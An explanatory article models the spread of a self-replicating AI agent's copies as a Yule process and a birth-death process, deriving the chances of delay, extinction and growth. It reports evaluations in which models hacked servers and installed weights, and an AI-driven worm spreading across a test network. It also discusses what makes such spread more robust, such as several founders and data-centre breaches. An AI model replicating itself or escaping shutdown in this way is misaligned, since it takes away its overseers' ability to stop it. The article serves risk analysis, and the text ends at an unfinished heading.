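# Do unchecked copies of a self-replicating AI agent follow a Yule process, and can their spread fail to start?

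## A self-copying AI agent as a growing population

A self-replicating AI agent is a program that runs a language model, acts through software tools, and can set up running copies of itself on other computers without human help. Each copy can do the same, so their number can grow like a colony of bacteria. The Yule process is probability theory's standard model for the simplest growth of this kind. It assumes that every member of a population produces new members at the same constant rate, independently of the others, and that no member ever disappears. The model gives the chance of each population size at each moment, including the chance that the first copy, called the founder, is still alone. Determining whether copies of an AI agent behave this way, and whether their spread can fail to start, first requires some definitions.

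The concern took its present form in 2023, when Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, gave the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" to a cluster of abilities: making money, turning it into computing power, installing the model's own weights on new machines, and changing strategy when a plan fails. (Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and the necessary hardware can run the model.) They worried partly about scale, because an assessor would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over years of running time. The four agents they built on GPT-4 and Claude finished only the easiest of twelve test tasks, and they judged these agents far from having the full set of abilities. In *RepliBench*, Black, Stickland and colleagues (2025) still found no credible threat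 in five leading models, though the component skills were improving rapidly. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, explain that the ability gets so much attention because a developer can normally stop a model by switching off its servers, but can't once copies run on other people's machines.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In 81% of the runs it did not refuse, it broke into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a running model there. It installed the weights of Qwen, a freely downloadable model, rather than its own. A smaller Qwen model did copy its own weights, through three machines in succession. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) observed an AI-driven worm reach up to seven generations on an isolated network of 33 hosts.

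### What counts as a copy

A model of growth has to count only running copies of an agent that can make more copies. Anyone can download Qwen's weights, and a thousand people may keep them on a disk, but those stored files can't copy themselves.

Researchers who test replication take much the same view. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as the unsupervised deployment on other machines of a complete, functional replica, including its weights, application code and runtime environment. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, require the replica to have the same functions as the original, because only then could it replicate in turn. In the "Recursive Replication" test of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the agent must deploy a copy of itself across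 a network, and the examiners then check whether the copy can do the same.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026) give the most careful definition in *Ecology of AI Agents*. Their population consists of active AI systems. A system becomes a unit when it begins to take part and can contribute to later attempts to add units. Copying weights, renting a server or restarting a program adds a unit only if it results in another such system. A controller and the subagents it directs count as one unit if they act as one system, so an agent that opens twenty helper processes for a single job still counts as one unit.

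A "working copy" here means a running instance of the agent that can make further copies. This is slightly narrower than Crawley and Tanaka's unit, which also includes existing AI systems that the population recruits. The founder counts as a working copy, so the population starts at one.

Air and colleagues count a run as a success when the new installation answers requests, whether or not it could go on to attack another machine. Their success rate may therefore include installations that are not working copies under the definition above.

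### What "unchecked" assumes

An unchecked population has no removals, no shortage of machines and no interference. No removals means that every working copy keeps running, because nobody shuts it down and no stolen account it runs on expires. No shortage means that the thousandth copy finds a new machine as easily as the first did. Interference is anything that slows the copying itself, such as a fix for the software flaw the agent uses to get into machines.

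Palisade Research, the organisation behind the tests by Air and colleagues, built a public simulator on nearly the same assumptions. It uses the measured copying times and success rates, lets each copy make further copies, and assumes unlimited targets. The Decoder reported in *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* that Opus produced 13,000 replicas in twelve hours in the simulation, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade presents the figure as an upper limit.

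"No removals" is a more realistic assumption than "no shortage". One replication in the tests took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion, so "no removals" could be a fair approximation for the first hours of an outbreak. But a target needs graphics processors with enough memory to run the model, and few servers on the open internet have them. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers that are reachable and exploitable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. In their tests, the prompt named the target, so the agents did not have to search for one, and the target had an exploitable flaw and no added defences.

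The analysis starts from these assumptions because they all favour the spread. If an unchecked population can still fail to start, chance alone is the cause. For a given copying rate, removals, scarcity and interference can only make failure more likely.

### Rates and waiting times

The copying rate, λ, is the expected number of new working copies that one working copy makes per unit of time. At λ = 0.4 per hour, a hundred working copies together make about four new ones in six minutes.

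The rate λ combines several quantities that an experimenter might measure separately. In Crawley and Tanaka's notation, an attempt lasts τ on average, succeeds with probability q, and adds κ units when it succeeds, so the rate is κq/τ. If attempts last half an hour, succeed one time in five, and add one copy per success, the rate is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 per hour. The rate also depends on whether the agent tries at all, so λ = 0 for an agent that could copy itself but never tries. Air and colleagues instructed their agents to replicate, and they note that AISI had reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations.

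A constant rate fixes the chances for the wait until the next copy. In a very short stretch of time h, a working copy makes a new one with probability close to λh. Cut a longer period t into n equal slices. The chance of no new copy in any of them is (1 − λt/n)^n, and as the slices shrink this approaches

P(no copy within time t) = e^{−λt}.

A wait with this property has an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. At 0.4 per hour, the mean wait is two and a half hours. There is a 37% chance that a given working copy has made no new copies after two and a half hours, and a 14% chance that it has made none after five.

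The exponential wait is also memoryless. If s hours have passed without a copy, the chance of waiting at least t more hours is e^{−λ(s+t)} divided by e^{−λs}, which is e^{−λt}, the same as at the start. For someone who knows λ, the time already waited therefore doesn't help predict the remaining wait. The exponential is the only continuous distribution with this property, so assuming a constant rate is equivalent to assuming memorylessness.

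This is an idealisation for an AI agent. Copying more than a hundred gigabytes of weights and starting a server takes time, so a new copy cannot appear in the first minute, and an attempt that has run for forty minutes is closer to finishing than one that has just begun.

### Independence

The Yule process also assumes that each copy's fate is independent of the others'. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026), a mathematical survey, describes the classical version of such a population as individuals that reproduce "without any interaction or competition". AI copies would violate the independence assumption if they worked together or competed for the same server. They would also violate it if they shared a common cause of failure, such as a security update that defeats all of them on the same day.

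The chance that no new copies appear depends on whether existing copies succeed or fail independently. At a rate of 0.4 new copies per hour, one working copy has a 67% chance of making none in the next hour. If two copies are independent, the chance that both make none is 0.67 × 0.67, or 45%. If both depend on the same software flaw, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 67%. The expected number of new copies is the same in both cases.

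### Averages and distributions

The average number of copies per founder can hide how often the spread fails to start. Suppose a hundred founders each run for a day on a separate network. If every founder makes two copies, the average is two and every founder has spread. If ten founders make twenty copies each and the rest make none, the average is still two, but 90% of founders have made no copies. Telling these cases apart requires the distribution, which is the full list of possible outcomes with their probabilities.

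Experiments on a related problem found something like the uneven version. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) follows malicious content that AI agents pass to one another through the material they share. Among agents infected early enough to have plenty of time to pass it on, 43% infected no other agent, and the most active fifth caused 62% of the infections. These percentages do not carry over to self-replication, because the content spread between existing agents rather than through agents copying themselves, but they show that agents in one system can differ widely in how much they spread.

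### Four meanings of "spread never starts"

A statement such as "there is a 30% chance that spread never starts" can refer to at least four events. N(t) is the number of working copies at time t, with N(0) = 1.

- **No copy by time t.** The founder has made nothing so far. This always refers to a deadline, and a copy may appear a minute after it.
- **The founder never makes a copy.** Here there is no deadline. The founder may run for ever without success, or someone may shut it down first.
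- **The line dies out.** At some time N(t) = 0, and no working copy is left to make another. The usual name for this is extinction.
- **The population never reaches size m.** N(t) stays below some chosen number, perhaps the number at which defenders could no longer keep up.

An example shows how these claims differ. A founder starts at 9 a.m. and makes its first copy at noon. An administrator shuts down the founder at 1 p.m. and the copy at 3 p.m., before either makes another copy. At 11 a.m. no copy exists yet, but the founder does later make one. The line dies out at 3 p.m., and the population never reaches three.

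Neither extinction nor staying small implies the other. A line of copies can grow past a thousand and then die out when a software company fixes the flaw they all used. Another can stay at five copies indefinitely because it has run out of machines. Extinction is possible only in a model that includes removals. An unchecked population cannot go extinct, because its founder is never removed.

### How researchers have modelled AI replication so far

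Crawley and Tanaka begin with a growth equation of the kind ecologists use. For agents that work independently, the population at time t is

N(t) = N(0) · exp[(κq − μ)t/τ],

where μ is the fraction of units lost during an average attempt. They assume that computing power and credentials do not run short over the range they model, so setting μ to zero gives the unchecked case. They put the equation forward as the baseline for a theory of collaborating agents, and as a prediction made before anyone has observed such a take-off.

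The equation is deterministic, so each starting size gives one curve. When additions outpace losses, a population that starts at one copy begins to rise immediately and soon reaches 1.3. No actual population has 1.3 members, but the figure makes sense as an average over many possible histories. That average does not distinguish the histories in which the founder is still the only copy. An equation of this form cannot give the probability of any of the four events.

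Other recent work does include chance, mostly through the Galton–Watson process, in which each member of a generation independently leaves a random number of offspring in the next. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, uses such branching models for self-copying agents and shows that unauthorised copies can accumulate even though each of their lines dies out, if a growing authorised population keeps starting new lines. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, treats a coding agent that launches further agents as a Galton–Watson process with a sharp threshold between dying out and growing. *EVOMAL* (2026) computes extinction probabilities for a malicious skill that spreads among coding agents, and *AgentWorm* (2026) uses an epidemic model for an attack that passes between agents already running.

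A Galton–Watson process tracks a population by generation rather than by time. It can give the chance that a line ever dies out, but finding the chance that the founder is still alone after five hours requires an assumption about how long copying takes. The Yule process assumes that the time each individual takes to produce a copy is exponentially distributed. No published work appears to have applied the Yule process by name to copies of an AI agent.

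## The Yule process and what its geometric law says about a failure to start

### Yule's genera

The Yule process comes from evolutionary biology. In the early 1920s the botanist John Christopher Willis argued that the genera (groups of closely related species) with the most species are generally the oldest. Rosenberg, Stadler and Steel trace the model to Willis's friendship with the British statistician George Udny Yule, who saw that the idea needed a theory of chance. Their centenary introduction, *A mathematical theory of evolution*, takes its title from Yule's paper.

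Yule (1925), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evolution*, starts each genus with one species. In any short interval, every species has the same small chance of producing a new one by a sudden mutation, and the parent species continues to exist. This chance stays constant over time. Yule admitted that these assumptions were "unlikely to be in accordance with the facts" and made them to keep the mathematics simple.

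When the model is applied to an AI agent, a species corresponds to a working copy, and a genus corresponds to a founder with all its descendants. A monotypic genus, one that still has only one species, corresponds to a founder that has not yet copied itself. Yule calculated what share of genera of a given age are still monotypic, and the same calculation gives the chance that a founder is still alone at that age.

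Yule did not count new species that natural selection destroys at birth. Their counterpart here is an installation that fails or can't copy itself further, which appears in the model only as a lower λ. Yule also left out what he called cataclysms, such as an ice age, which destroy many species at once. He believed this would not harm the result. Pennell and MacPherson (2024), in *Reading Yule in light of the history and present of macroevolution*, point out that later work proved him wrong, because the formulas hold only if nothing except the appearance of new species changes the size of a genus. The absence of extinction is therefore an assumption of the Yule process, so no calculation within the model can be evidence for it.

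MacTutor's *McKendrick, Anderson Gray* credits an army doctor, not Yule, with what appears to be the earliest treatment of such a process. McKendrick (1914), in *Studies on the Theory of Continuous Probabilities*, started from the problem of how white blood cells take up bacteria. Lambert (2024), in *Ages, sizes and (trees within) trees of taxa and of urns*, recounts that the physicist Wendell Furry reinvented the process in 1937, and that neither he nor the probabilists who developed it over the next dozen years cited Yule. Yule learned that the process bore his name only a few weeks before he died in 1951.

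### From the rate equations to the geometric law

P_n(t) is the probability that exactly n working copies exist at time t, starting from one founder at time zero. In a very short time h, each copy makes a new one with probability close to λh. If n copies run independently, the population therefore grows by one with probability close to nλh. The probability of two new copies in that time is of order h², small enough to ignore as h shrinks.

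There are two ways to have n copies at time t + h. Either there were already n at time t and none of them made a copy, or there were n − 1 and one of them did. So

P_n(t + h) ≈ P_n(t)(1 − nλh) + P_{n−1}(t)(n − 1)λh.

Subtracting P_n(t) from both sides, dividing by h and letting h shrink to zero gives the rate equations:

dP_n/dt = −nλP_n + (n − 1)λP_{n−1}.

At time zero, P_1 = 1 and every other probability is zero. The review *Reading tree leaves* solves the equations in order of size, which works because each one involves only its own size and the one below it.

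For n = 1 nothing flows in from below, since a population never has zero members. The equation is dP_1/dt = −λP_1, and its solution is

P_1(t) = e^{−λt}.

This is the exponential wait for the founder's first copy.

For n = 2 the equation is dP_2/dt = −2λP_2 + λe^{−λt}. Multiply both sides by e^{2λt} and move the term in P_2 to the left. The left side is then the derivative of e^{2λt}P_2, and the right side is λe^{λt}. Integrating from time zero gives e^{2λt}P_2 = e^{λt} − 1, so

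P_2(t) = e^{−λt}(1 − e^{−λt}).

For n = 3, multiply by e^{3λt} instead. The derivative of e^{3λt}P_3 turns out to be 2λe^{λt}(e^{λt} − 1), which is also the derivative of (e^{λt} − 1)². Hence

P_3(t) = e^{−λt}(1 − e^{−λt})².

Yule worked out four terms in this way and declared the general form obvious. An induction confirms it. If the pattern holds for n − 1, then the derivative of e^{nλt}P_n equals (n − 1)λe^{λt}(e^{λt} − 1)^{n−2}. That is the derivative of (e^{λt} − 1)^{n−1}, and both quantities are zero at time zero, so they are equal at all times. Dividing by e^{nλt} gives the law:

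P(N = n) = e^{−λt}(1 − e^{−λt})^{n−1} for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

This is a geometric distribution, so at any time t each probability is the same fraction, 1 − e^{−λt}, of the one before. The fraction rises from zero towards one, so almost all the probability is at n = 1 early on and later spreads over a growing range of sizes.

A geometric distribution that starts at one with parameter p has mean 1/p and variance (1 − p)/p². Putting p = e^{−λt} gives

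mean = e^{λt} and variance = e^{λt}(e^{λt} − 1).

Pennell and MacPherson find it surprising that Yule never worked out the variance. The variance matters for a forecast because its square root, the standard deviation, is almost as large as the mean once the mean is large. Someone who predicts the average number of copies can then expect to be wrong by about as much as the average itself.

*A Delayed Yule Process* (Dascaliuc, Michalowski and colleagues, 2016) describes the same process using particles that each live for an exponentially distributed time and are then replaced by two new ones. The count is the same whether a founder keeps running and adds one copy or vanishes and leaves two. Because the exponential wait is memoryless, a copy that has just replicated faces the same distribution of waiting times as a new one. The law therefore doesn't depend on which of two identical instances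 is the original.

The mean matches Crawley and Tanaka's growth equation without losses, but two processes with the same mean can differ in the chance of a late start. In their model, one success may add several units at once, whereas the rate equations above add only one copy at a time. Suppose each success adds four copies, but successes come a quarter as often. The mean is still e^{λt}, but the chance that the founder is still alone rises from e^{−λt} to e^{−λt/4}. When the mean reaches 1,024, that chance is 18% instead of 0.1%. An agent that breaks into a data centre and starts copies on several machines at once would be closer to this case than to Yule's.

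### Ten days with a mean that doubles daily

Suppose the average population doubles every day. Then e^{λ} = 2, so λ = 0.693 per day, and the mean after t days is 2^t.

| Days | Mean number of copies | Median | Chance that the founder is still alone | Chance of 1,000 copies or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 in 4 | practically zero |
| 5 | 32 | 22 | 1 in 32 | practically zero |
| 7 | 128 | 89 | 1 in 128 | 0.04% |
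| 10 | 1,024 | 710 | 1 in 1,024 | 38% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 11,357 | 1 in 16,384 | 94% |

After ten days the median is about 710, below the mean of 1,024, because a minority of very large populations pulls the mean up. Only 37% of histories exceed the mean. About 9% have a hundred copies or fewer, and about 5% have more than 3,000. The agent and its copying rate are the same in every history, so these differences are due only to chance.

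Yule thought in shares rather than probabilities. He imagined many genera starting at the same moment and asked what share would have one species, two species and so on after a given time. In those terms, if 1,024 founders start on separate networks, about one should still be alone on its network after ten days, and about 95 of the networks should have 100 copies or fewer.

The table applies to any unit of time, not just days. Yule measured time in doubling-periods so that fast and slow groups would follow the same schedule, and he estimated the doubling-period of flowering plants at two or three million years. At the 53-minute doubling time of Palisade's simulation, ten doublings would take just under nine hours. If the simulation's final count of 13,000 were the mean of a Yule process, the median would be about 9,000, one run in twenty would end with fewer than about 670 copies, and in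 one run out of 13,000 the founder would still have made no copies.

### Whether the spread can fail to start

The answer for an exact Yule process follows in five steps.

1. The founder makes copies at a constant rate λ, and λ is greater than zero. The chance that it has made none by time t is therefore e^{−λt}.
2. The mean population at time t is e^{λt}, so the chance that no copy exists yet is one divided by the mean. Any date by which the average population is large is also a date by which a lone founder is rare.
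3. A founder that never makes a copy has, in particular, made none by time t, whatever t is. The probability of this can't exceed e^{−λt} for any t. Since e^{−λt} falls below every positive number as t grows, the probability is zero.
4. The same reasoning covers larger sizes. The chance of fewer than m copies at time t is 1 − (1 − e^{−λt})^{m−1}, which also tends to zero. The population therefore passes every size sooner or later.
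5. Nothing removes a copy. The geometric law begins at n = 1 and gives no probability to n = 0, so the population can't die out.

Under these assumptions, unchecked spread starts with probability one and never ends, though its start may be delayed. A founder could conceivably fail to copy itself forever, just as a fair coin could land tails forever, but both events have probability zero.

Crawley and Tanaka reach a compatible result using averages. In their model, a population of independent agents grows when each attempt succeeds with a probability above μ/κ. Without losses this threshold is zero, so any positive probability of success is enough for growth.

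The spread is certain to start under weaker assumptions than the full Yule process makes. Only the founder is running until the first copy appears, so it makes no difference whether later copies would help each other, compete for machines or fail together. The first and third steps need only a founder that keeps running and keeps trying to copy itself at a constant positive rate. The conclusion no longer follows if someone can shut the founder down or if its rate falls quickly enough over time.

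Even when an agent is certain to start spreading, it can take a very long time. An agent that makes one copy per century on average will spread with certainty if it runs for ever, but there is a 90% chance that it will have made no copy after ten years. In practice, it is more useful to ask how likely the agent is to have copied itself by a given time. At one doubling a day, the chance that the founder has made no copy falls below 1% after 6.6 days and below one in a million after twenty.

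### Misreadings of the law

The most likely population size is one at every moment, because each probability in the geometric law is smaller than the one before it. But the most likely size can still be very unlikely, because the probability is spread over so many possible sizes. After ten days in the example, the founder is still alone with probability 0.0977%, the population is two with probability 0.0976%, and it is larger with probability 99.8%.

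A survey of real outbreaks could reinforce this mistake. The geometric law describes populations of the same age, but Yule noted that nobody can pick out a set of genera that all began at the same time. He therefore calculated the sizes of genera of mixed ages, where new genera keep appearing while old ones grow. The share with a single species then settles at a fixed level instead of falling to zero. For leaf beetles it was about 34%. Suppose new founders of AI populations kept appearing, so that the number of founders doubled as fast as the number of copies each one leaves. In the long run, half of all founders would be alone at any given moment because most would have started recently, but each would still go on to spread. The law for mixed ages is now called the "Yule distribution", and it is easy to confuse with the geometric law of the Yule process. Lambert explains that the Yule distribution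 has a much heavier tail, with far more very large populations.

Another mistake arises because textbooks call two distributions "geometric". One of them starts at zero, with P(X = n) = p(1 − p)^n for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Applying it to the number of working copies after ten days gives a 1 in 1,024 chance that none exists, although the founder is still running. This version correctly describes the number of new copies, N − 1, where zero means that the founder has added none. *Passage times of fast inhomogeneous immigration processes* (2025), a mathematical paper on groups of searchers that recruit further searchers, writes the Yule law in this form.

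The expression e^{−λt} is the probability that exactly one working copy exists at time t. It can be mistaken for the chance of extinction because it is the chance that nothing has happened yet. But e^{−λt} falls as t increases, because the founder has had more time to copy itself. A population that has died out stays dead, so the chance of extinction by time t cannot fall.

The wait for the first copy is memoryless, so a founder that has been alone for ten days is no closer to failure than it was at the start. Its expected population after another ten days is still 1,024.

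### How late the spread can be

An exact Yule process can only be late, and we can measure how late by T_m, the time at which the population first reaches m copies. While there are k copies, each has an independent exponential wait with rate λ, and the population grows when the first of these waits ends. The chance that none has ended after time t is (e^{−λt})^k = e^{−kλt}. The wait for the next copy is therefore exponential with rate kλ and mean 1/(kλ), as *Passage times of fast inhomogeneous immigration processes* also states.

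Adding up the waits from one copy to m gives

mean of T_m = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(m − 1))/λ.

The waits are independent, so their variances also add up:

variance of T_m = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/(m − 1)²)/λ².

At one doubling a day, a population takes 10.8 days on average to reach a thousand copies, with a standard deviation of 1.85 days. The full distribution follows from the geometric law, because T_m is later than t exactly when there are fewer than m copies at time t:

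P(T_m > t) = 1 − (1 − e^{−λt})^{m−1}.

*Passage times* prints the formula with the exponent m, but summing the paper's own geometric law gives m − 1. By this formula, 90% of histories reach a thousand copies in 8.4 to 14.2 days.

The population takes 10.8 days on average to reach 1,000 copies, which is later than the date when the mean population, 2^t, passes 1,000, just before the end of day ten. The dates differ because a few early starters with huge populations can raise the mean size on a fixed date, while each history counts only once in the average date.

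Nearly all the uncertainty about the date comes from the first few copies. The founder's wait for its first copy contributes 61% of the variance of T_1000, and the waits up to the tenth copy together contribute 94%. A population takes 4.1 days on average to reach ten copies and another 6.7 days to reach a thousand, but the standard deviation of that second stage is less than half a day. The early waits matter more because growth from a single copy depends on one wait, while short and long waits average out across several hundred copies.

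For the same reason, a larger target does not make the date much less certain. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds π²/6, so the standard deviation at this copying rate never exceeds 1.86 days. A population takes 20.8 days on average to reach a million copies, with almost the same standard deviation as for a thousand.

As t grows, the ratio of the population to its mean, N(t)/e^{λt}, tends to an exponential distribution with mean one. This follows from the geometric law, because the chance that the ratio exceeds x is close to (1 − e^{−λt}) raised to the power xe^{λt}, and this approaches e^{−x}. The probabilist David Kendall proved the stronger result that, with probability one, the ratio settles to a fixed value W within each history. Chance decides W early on, and afterwards the population is close to We^{λt}. Dascaliuc and colleagues derive Kendall's result again as a special case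 of their own.

The expression We^{λt} equals e^{λ(t + s)}, where s = (ln W)/λ, so early luck shifts the whole growth curve forwards or backwards in time without changing its shape. Morris, Maclean and Black (2023), in *Computation of random time-shift distributions for stochastic population models*, apply this idea to epidemics. In their simulations, an infection that starts with one person among a million produces curves of nearly the same shape that peak at different times, depending on what happened in the first few infections. They have to leave out the runs in which the infection dies out, which cannot happen in a Yule process.

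In the doubling example, a population with W = 1/2 is one day behind the mean curve, and one with W = 1/4 is two days behind. The chance of running more than d days behind is 1 − exp(−2^{−d}), which is 39% for one day, 12% for three days and 0.8% for a week. A population that never catches up would have W = 0, which has probability zero.

If nobody has seen a second copy a week after a founder escaped, chance may explain the delay, but at this copying rate a delay that long happens in only 1 of 128 cases. Once there are a few dozen copies, chance will do little more to slow the growth, so the period in which it can delay the spread is short.

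### Several founders

The same equations cover a spread that starts from k founders. *Markov birth-and-death dynamics of populations* (2015) notes that a Yule process with several founders is the sum of independent processes with one founder each. Every founder's line then follows the geometric law with p = e^{−λt}. A total of n copies can divide into k lines, each with at least one member, in "n − 1 choose k − 1" ways, and each division has the probability p^k(1 − p)^{n−k}. Hence

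P(N = n) = C(n − 1, k − 1) e^{−kλt}(1 − e^{−λt})^{n−k} for n = k, k + 1 and so on,

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of divisions. This is the negative binomial distribution. Its mean is ke^{λt} and its variance is ke^{λt}(e^{λt} − 1), both k times the figures for one founder.

The chance that none of k founders has made a copy by time t is e^{−kλt}. For a given copying rate λ, this depends only on kt, the founders' total running time. At one doubling a day, ten independent founders have a 1 in 1,024 chance of making no copy in a day, the same as one founder has over ten days. An agent that begins as ten instances is therefore much less likely to start late than one that begins as a single instance.

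The growth of a population with several founders is also easier to predict. In the long run, the standard deviation is about as large as the mean for a single founder, and about the mean divided by the square root of k for k founders. A population with ten founders has a mean of 10,240 copies after ten days, with a standard deviation of about 3,200. It takes 6.7 days on average to reach a thousand copies, the same average time that a population with one founder takes to grow from ten copies to a thousand.

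## Removal of copies and the chance that the line dies out

In a Yule process, copies are never removed, so a founder may be slow to copy itself but its line cannot die out. Real copies can stop running for many reasons. Crawley and Tanaka list using up their computing budget, losing access to the resources they run on, and being detected or shut down by defenders. Once the model includes such losses, the spread can fail to start, and for constant rates the probability of this has a simple formula.

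The removal rate, μ, is the chance per unit of time that a given working copy disappears for any of these reasons. The simplest assumption mirrors the one for copying: μ is the same for every copy at every moment, and copies disappear independently. A copy's lifetime is then exponentially distributed with mean 1/μ. Crawley and Tanaka also assume a constant rate of loss. They think it would fit credentials that expire at a steady rate, or defenders whose chance of finding a copy doesn't depend on how many there are. (Their μ counts losses per attempt, so dividing it by the length of an attempt gives the rate per unit of time.)

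### The linear birth–death process

If each copy is duplicated at a constant rate λ and removed at a constant rate μ, the population follows a linear birth–death process. It is called linear because the total rates, nλ and nμ, are proportional to the number of copies n. In Lambert's description, when n copies are running, the wait until the next duplication or removal is exponential with rate n(λ + μ). That event adds a copy with probability λ/(λ + μ) and removes one with probability μ/(λ + μ), regardless of n and the length of the wait.

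Yule came close to this model near the end of his 1925 paper, where he let species die out at a constant rate and obtained an exponential curve whose growth rate is the speciation rate minus the extinction rate. William Feller introduced the full process in 1939, in a paper written in German. Baake and Wakolbinger (2015) explain in *Feller's Contributions to Mathematical Biology* that he combined Vito Volterra's deterministic equations for animal populations with Andrey Kolmogorov's new theory of random processes. Feller showed that the mean of the linear birth–death process follows the deterministic equation exactly, so a line with one founder has mean size e^{(λ−μ)t} at time t.

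Different rates of copying and removal can produce the same average number of copies. If each copy replicates at a rate of λ = 0.5 per day and none are removed (μ = 0), a founder's line averages 148 copies after ten days and cannot die out. If the copying rate is λ = 5 per day and the removal rate is μ = 4.5, the average after ten days is again 148, but nine lines in ten eventually die out. Crawley and Tanaka's growth equation gives the same curve for both cases.

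### Deriving the extinction probability

P_n(t) is again the probability of n working copies at time t. A population of n can now also arise from one of n + 1 that loses a member, so the rate equations become

dP_n/dt = −n(λ + μ)P_n + (n − 1)λP_{n−1} + (n + 1)μP_{n+1}.

Feller pointed out in *On the Theory of Stochastic Processes, with Particular Reference to Applications* that one can no longer solve these equations in order of size, because each now also involves the next larger size. He credited the full solution to C. Palm, who worked on the theory of telephone exchanges. Kendall solved the harder case in which both rates change over time in his 1948 paper *On the Generalized "Birth-and-Death" Process*.

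The extinction probability P_0(t), the chance that the line has died out by time t, has a shorter derivation. It divides a period of length h + t into a short interval h at the start of a founder's life and the time t that follows.

- With probability close to μh, the founder disappears and the line is dead.
- With probability close to λh, the founder makes a copy. Two independent lines now exist, and both die out within time t with probability P_0(t)².
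- Otherwise nothing happens, and the founder's line dies out within time t with probability P_0(t).

Adding these together gives

P_0(t + h) ≈ μh + λhP_0(t)² + (1 − λh − μh)P_0(t).

Subtracting P_0(t), dividing by h and letting h shrink to zero gives

dP_0/dt = μ − (λ + μ)P_0 + λP_0² = (1 − P_0)(μ − λP_0).

To solve this, let u = (μ − λP_0)/(1 − P_0). Differentiating u and substituting the equation above gives du/dt = −(λ − μ)u. Since P_0 is zero at the start, u begins at μ, and so u = μe^{−(λ−μ)t}. Solving for P_0 gives

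P_0(t) = μ(e^{(λ−μ)t} − 1)/(λe^{(λ−μ)t} − μ).

If λ is greater than μ, the exponential terms dominate as t grows, and the probability approaches μ/λ. If μ is greater than λ, the exponential terms vanish and the probability approaches one. If the rates are equal, the differential equation reduces to dP_0/dt = λ(1 − P_0)², whose solution, P_0(t) = λt/(1 + λt), also approaches one. If μ = 0, the probability is zero at all times, as in a Yule process.

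The result is simpler in terms of the reproduction number R = λ/μ, the mean number of copies that one copy makes before it disappears. If R is above one, the line dies out with probability 1/R. Otherwise, it is certain to die out. Epidemiologists use the same rule for new diseases. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, a review of how new diseases establish themselves, describes R above one as necessary but not sufficient for a pathogen to emerge, because the pathogen can still die out by chance.

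If λ and μ are both one per day, a line that starts with one copy is certain to die out eventually, even though the mean population stays at one. After ten days, ten lines in eleven have died out, and the remaining lines have eleven copies on average.

A line that is certain to die out can still produce copies first. When R is below one, the average number of members a line ever has, including the founder, is 1/(1 − R), which is ten at R = 0.9. A defender could therefore find several generations of copies from an agent that had no chance of lasting growth.

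### One copy a day and a mean lifetime of two days

Suppose λ = 1 and μ = 0.5 per day, so R = 2. The founder disappears before making a copy with probability μ/(λ + μ) = 1/3. The whole line dies out with probability μ/λ = 1/2. The difference of 1/6 is the probability that the founder copies itself but every member of the line later disappears.

A founder has a 1/3 chance of being removed before it copies itself and a 2/3 chance of copying itself first. If it copies itself, the line dies out only if both resulting lines do, so the chance x that the line eventually dies out satisfies x = 1/3 + (2/3)x². The solutions are 1/2 and 1. The probability that the line has died out by a given time starts at zero and rises toward the smaller solution, so x = 1/2.

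| Day | Mean number of copies | Chance that the line has died out | Mean among surviving lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 28% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 39% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 12 | 48% | 23 |
| 10 | 148 | 49.8% | 296 |
| 20 | 22,026 | 50.0% | 44,052 |

More than half of the extinctions happen on the first day, and about 96% happen within five days. Lines that die out have only two members on average over their whole history, counting the founder, so many failed outbreaks would leave little to find.

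If all that is known about a line is that it is still alive after five days, its chance of ever dying out is 4%. Age matters only because older surviving lines tend to have more copies. A five-day-old line known to consist of a single copy has a 50% chance of dying out, the same as a new founder.

With removals, a long period without copying is also strong evidence that the founder is no longer running. In this example, the founder has a 48% chance of making no copies in the first day, and in a little under half of those cases it is still running at the end of the day. If it has made no copies after three days, the chance that it is still running is about 3%.

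### The size of the lines that survive

The population size of a surviving line again follows a geometric distribution. The proof uses the generating function that Kendall used, G(z, t), which is the sum of all the terms P_n(t)z^n for a number z between zero and one. This function determines the whole distribution. The argument about the first short interval of the founder's life also applies to G, so G satisfies the same differential equation as P_0, but it starts at z instead of zero because there is exactly one copy at time zero.

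The same substitution solves the equation, and the answer is one linear expression in z divided by another. Expanding this fraction in powers of z gives coefficients that shrink by a constant factor β from n = 1 onwards. Hence

P(N = n, given survival to time t) = (1 − β)β^{n−1} for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

where β = λ(e^{(λ−μ)t} − 1)/(λe^{(λ−μ)t} − μ).

Without removals, β is 1 − e^{−λt}, and the distribution reduces to the Yule law. With removals, the mean size of a surviving line is 1/(1 − β) = (λe^{(λ−μ)t} − μ)/(λ − μ). On day ten of the example, this mean is 296, and half of the surviving lines have 205 copies or fewer.

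Feller wrote that, in the long run, the population will "either have died out or be exceedingly large". On day ten, only 1.7% of all lines have between one and ten copies, and by day twenty only about 0.01% do.

He also noted that removals increase the random variation in population size. The variance is (λ + μ)/(λ − μ) times that of a Yule process with the same mean. On day ten the standard deviation is 256 copies, compared with 148 for the Yule process. Much of this extra spread comes from the half of all lines that have no copies left. Few lines would therefore be close to the mean, which is also about 148 copies.

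### Why surviving outbreaks overstate early growth

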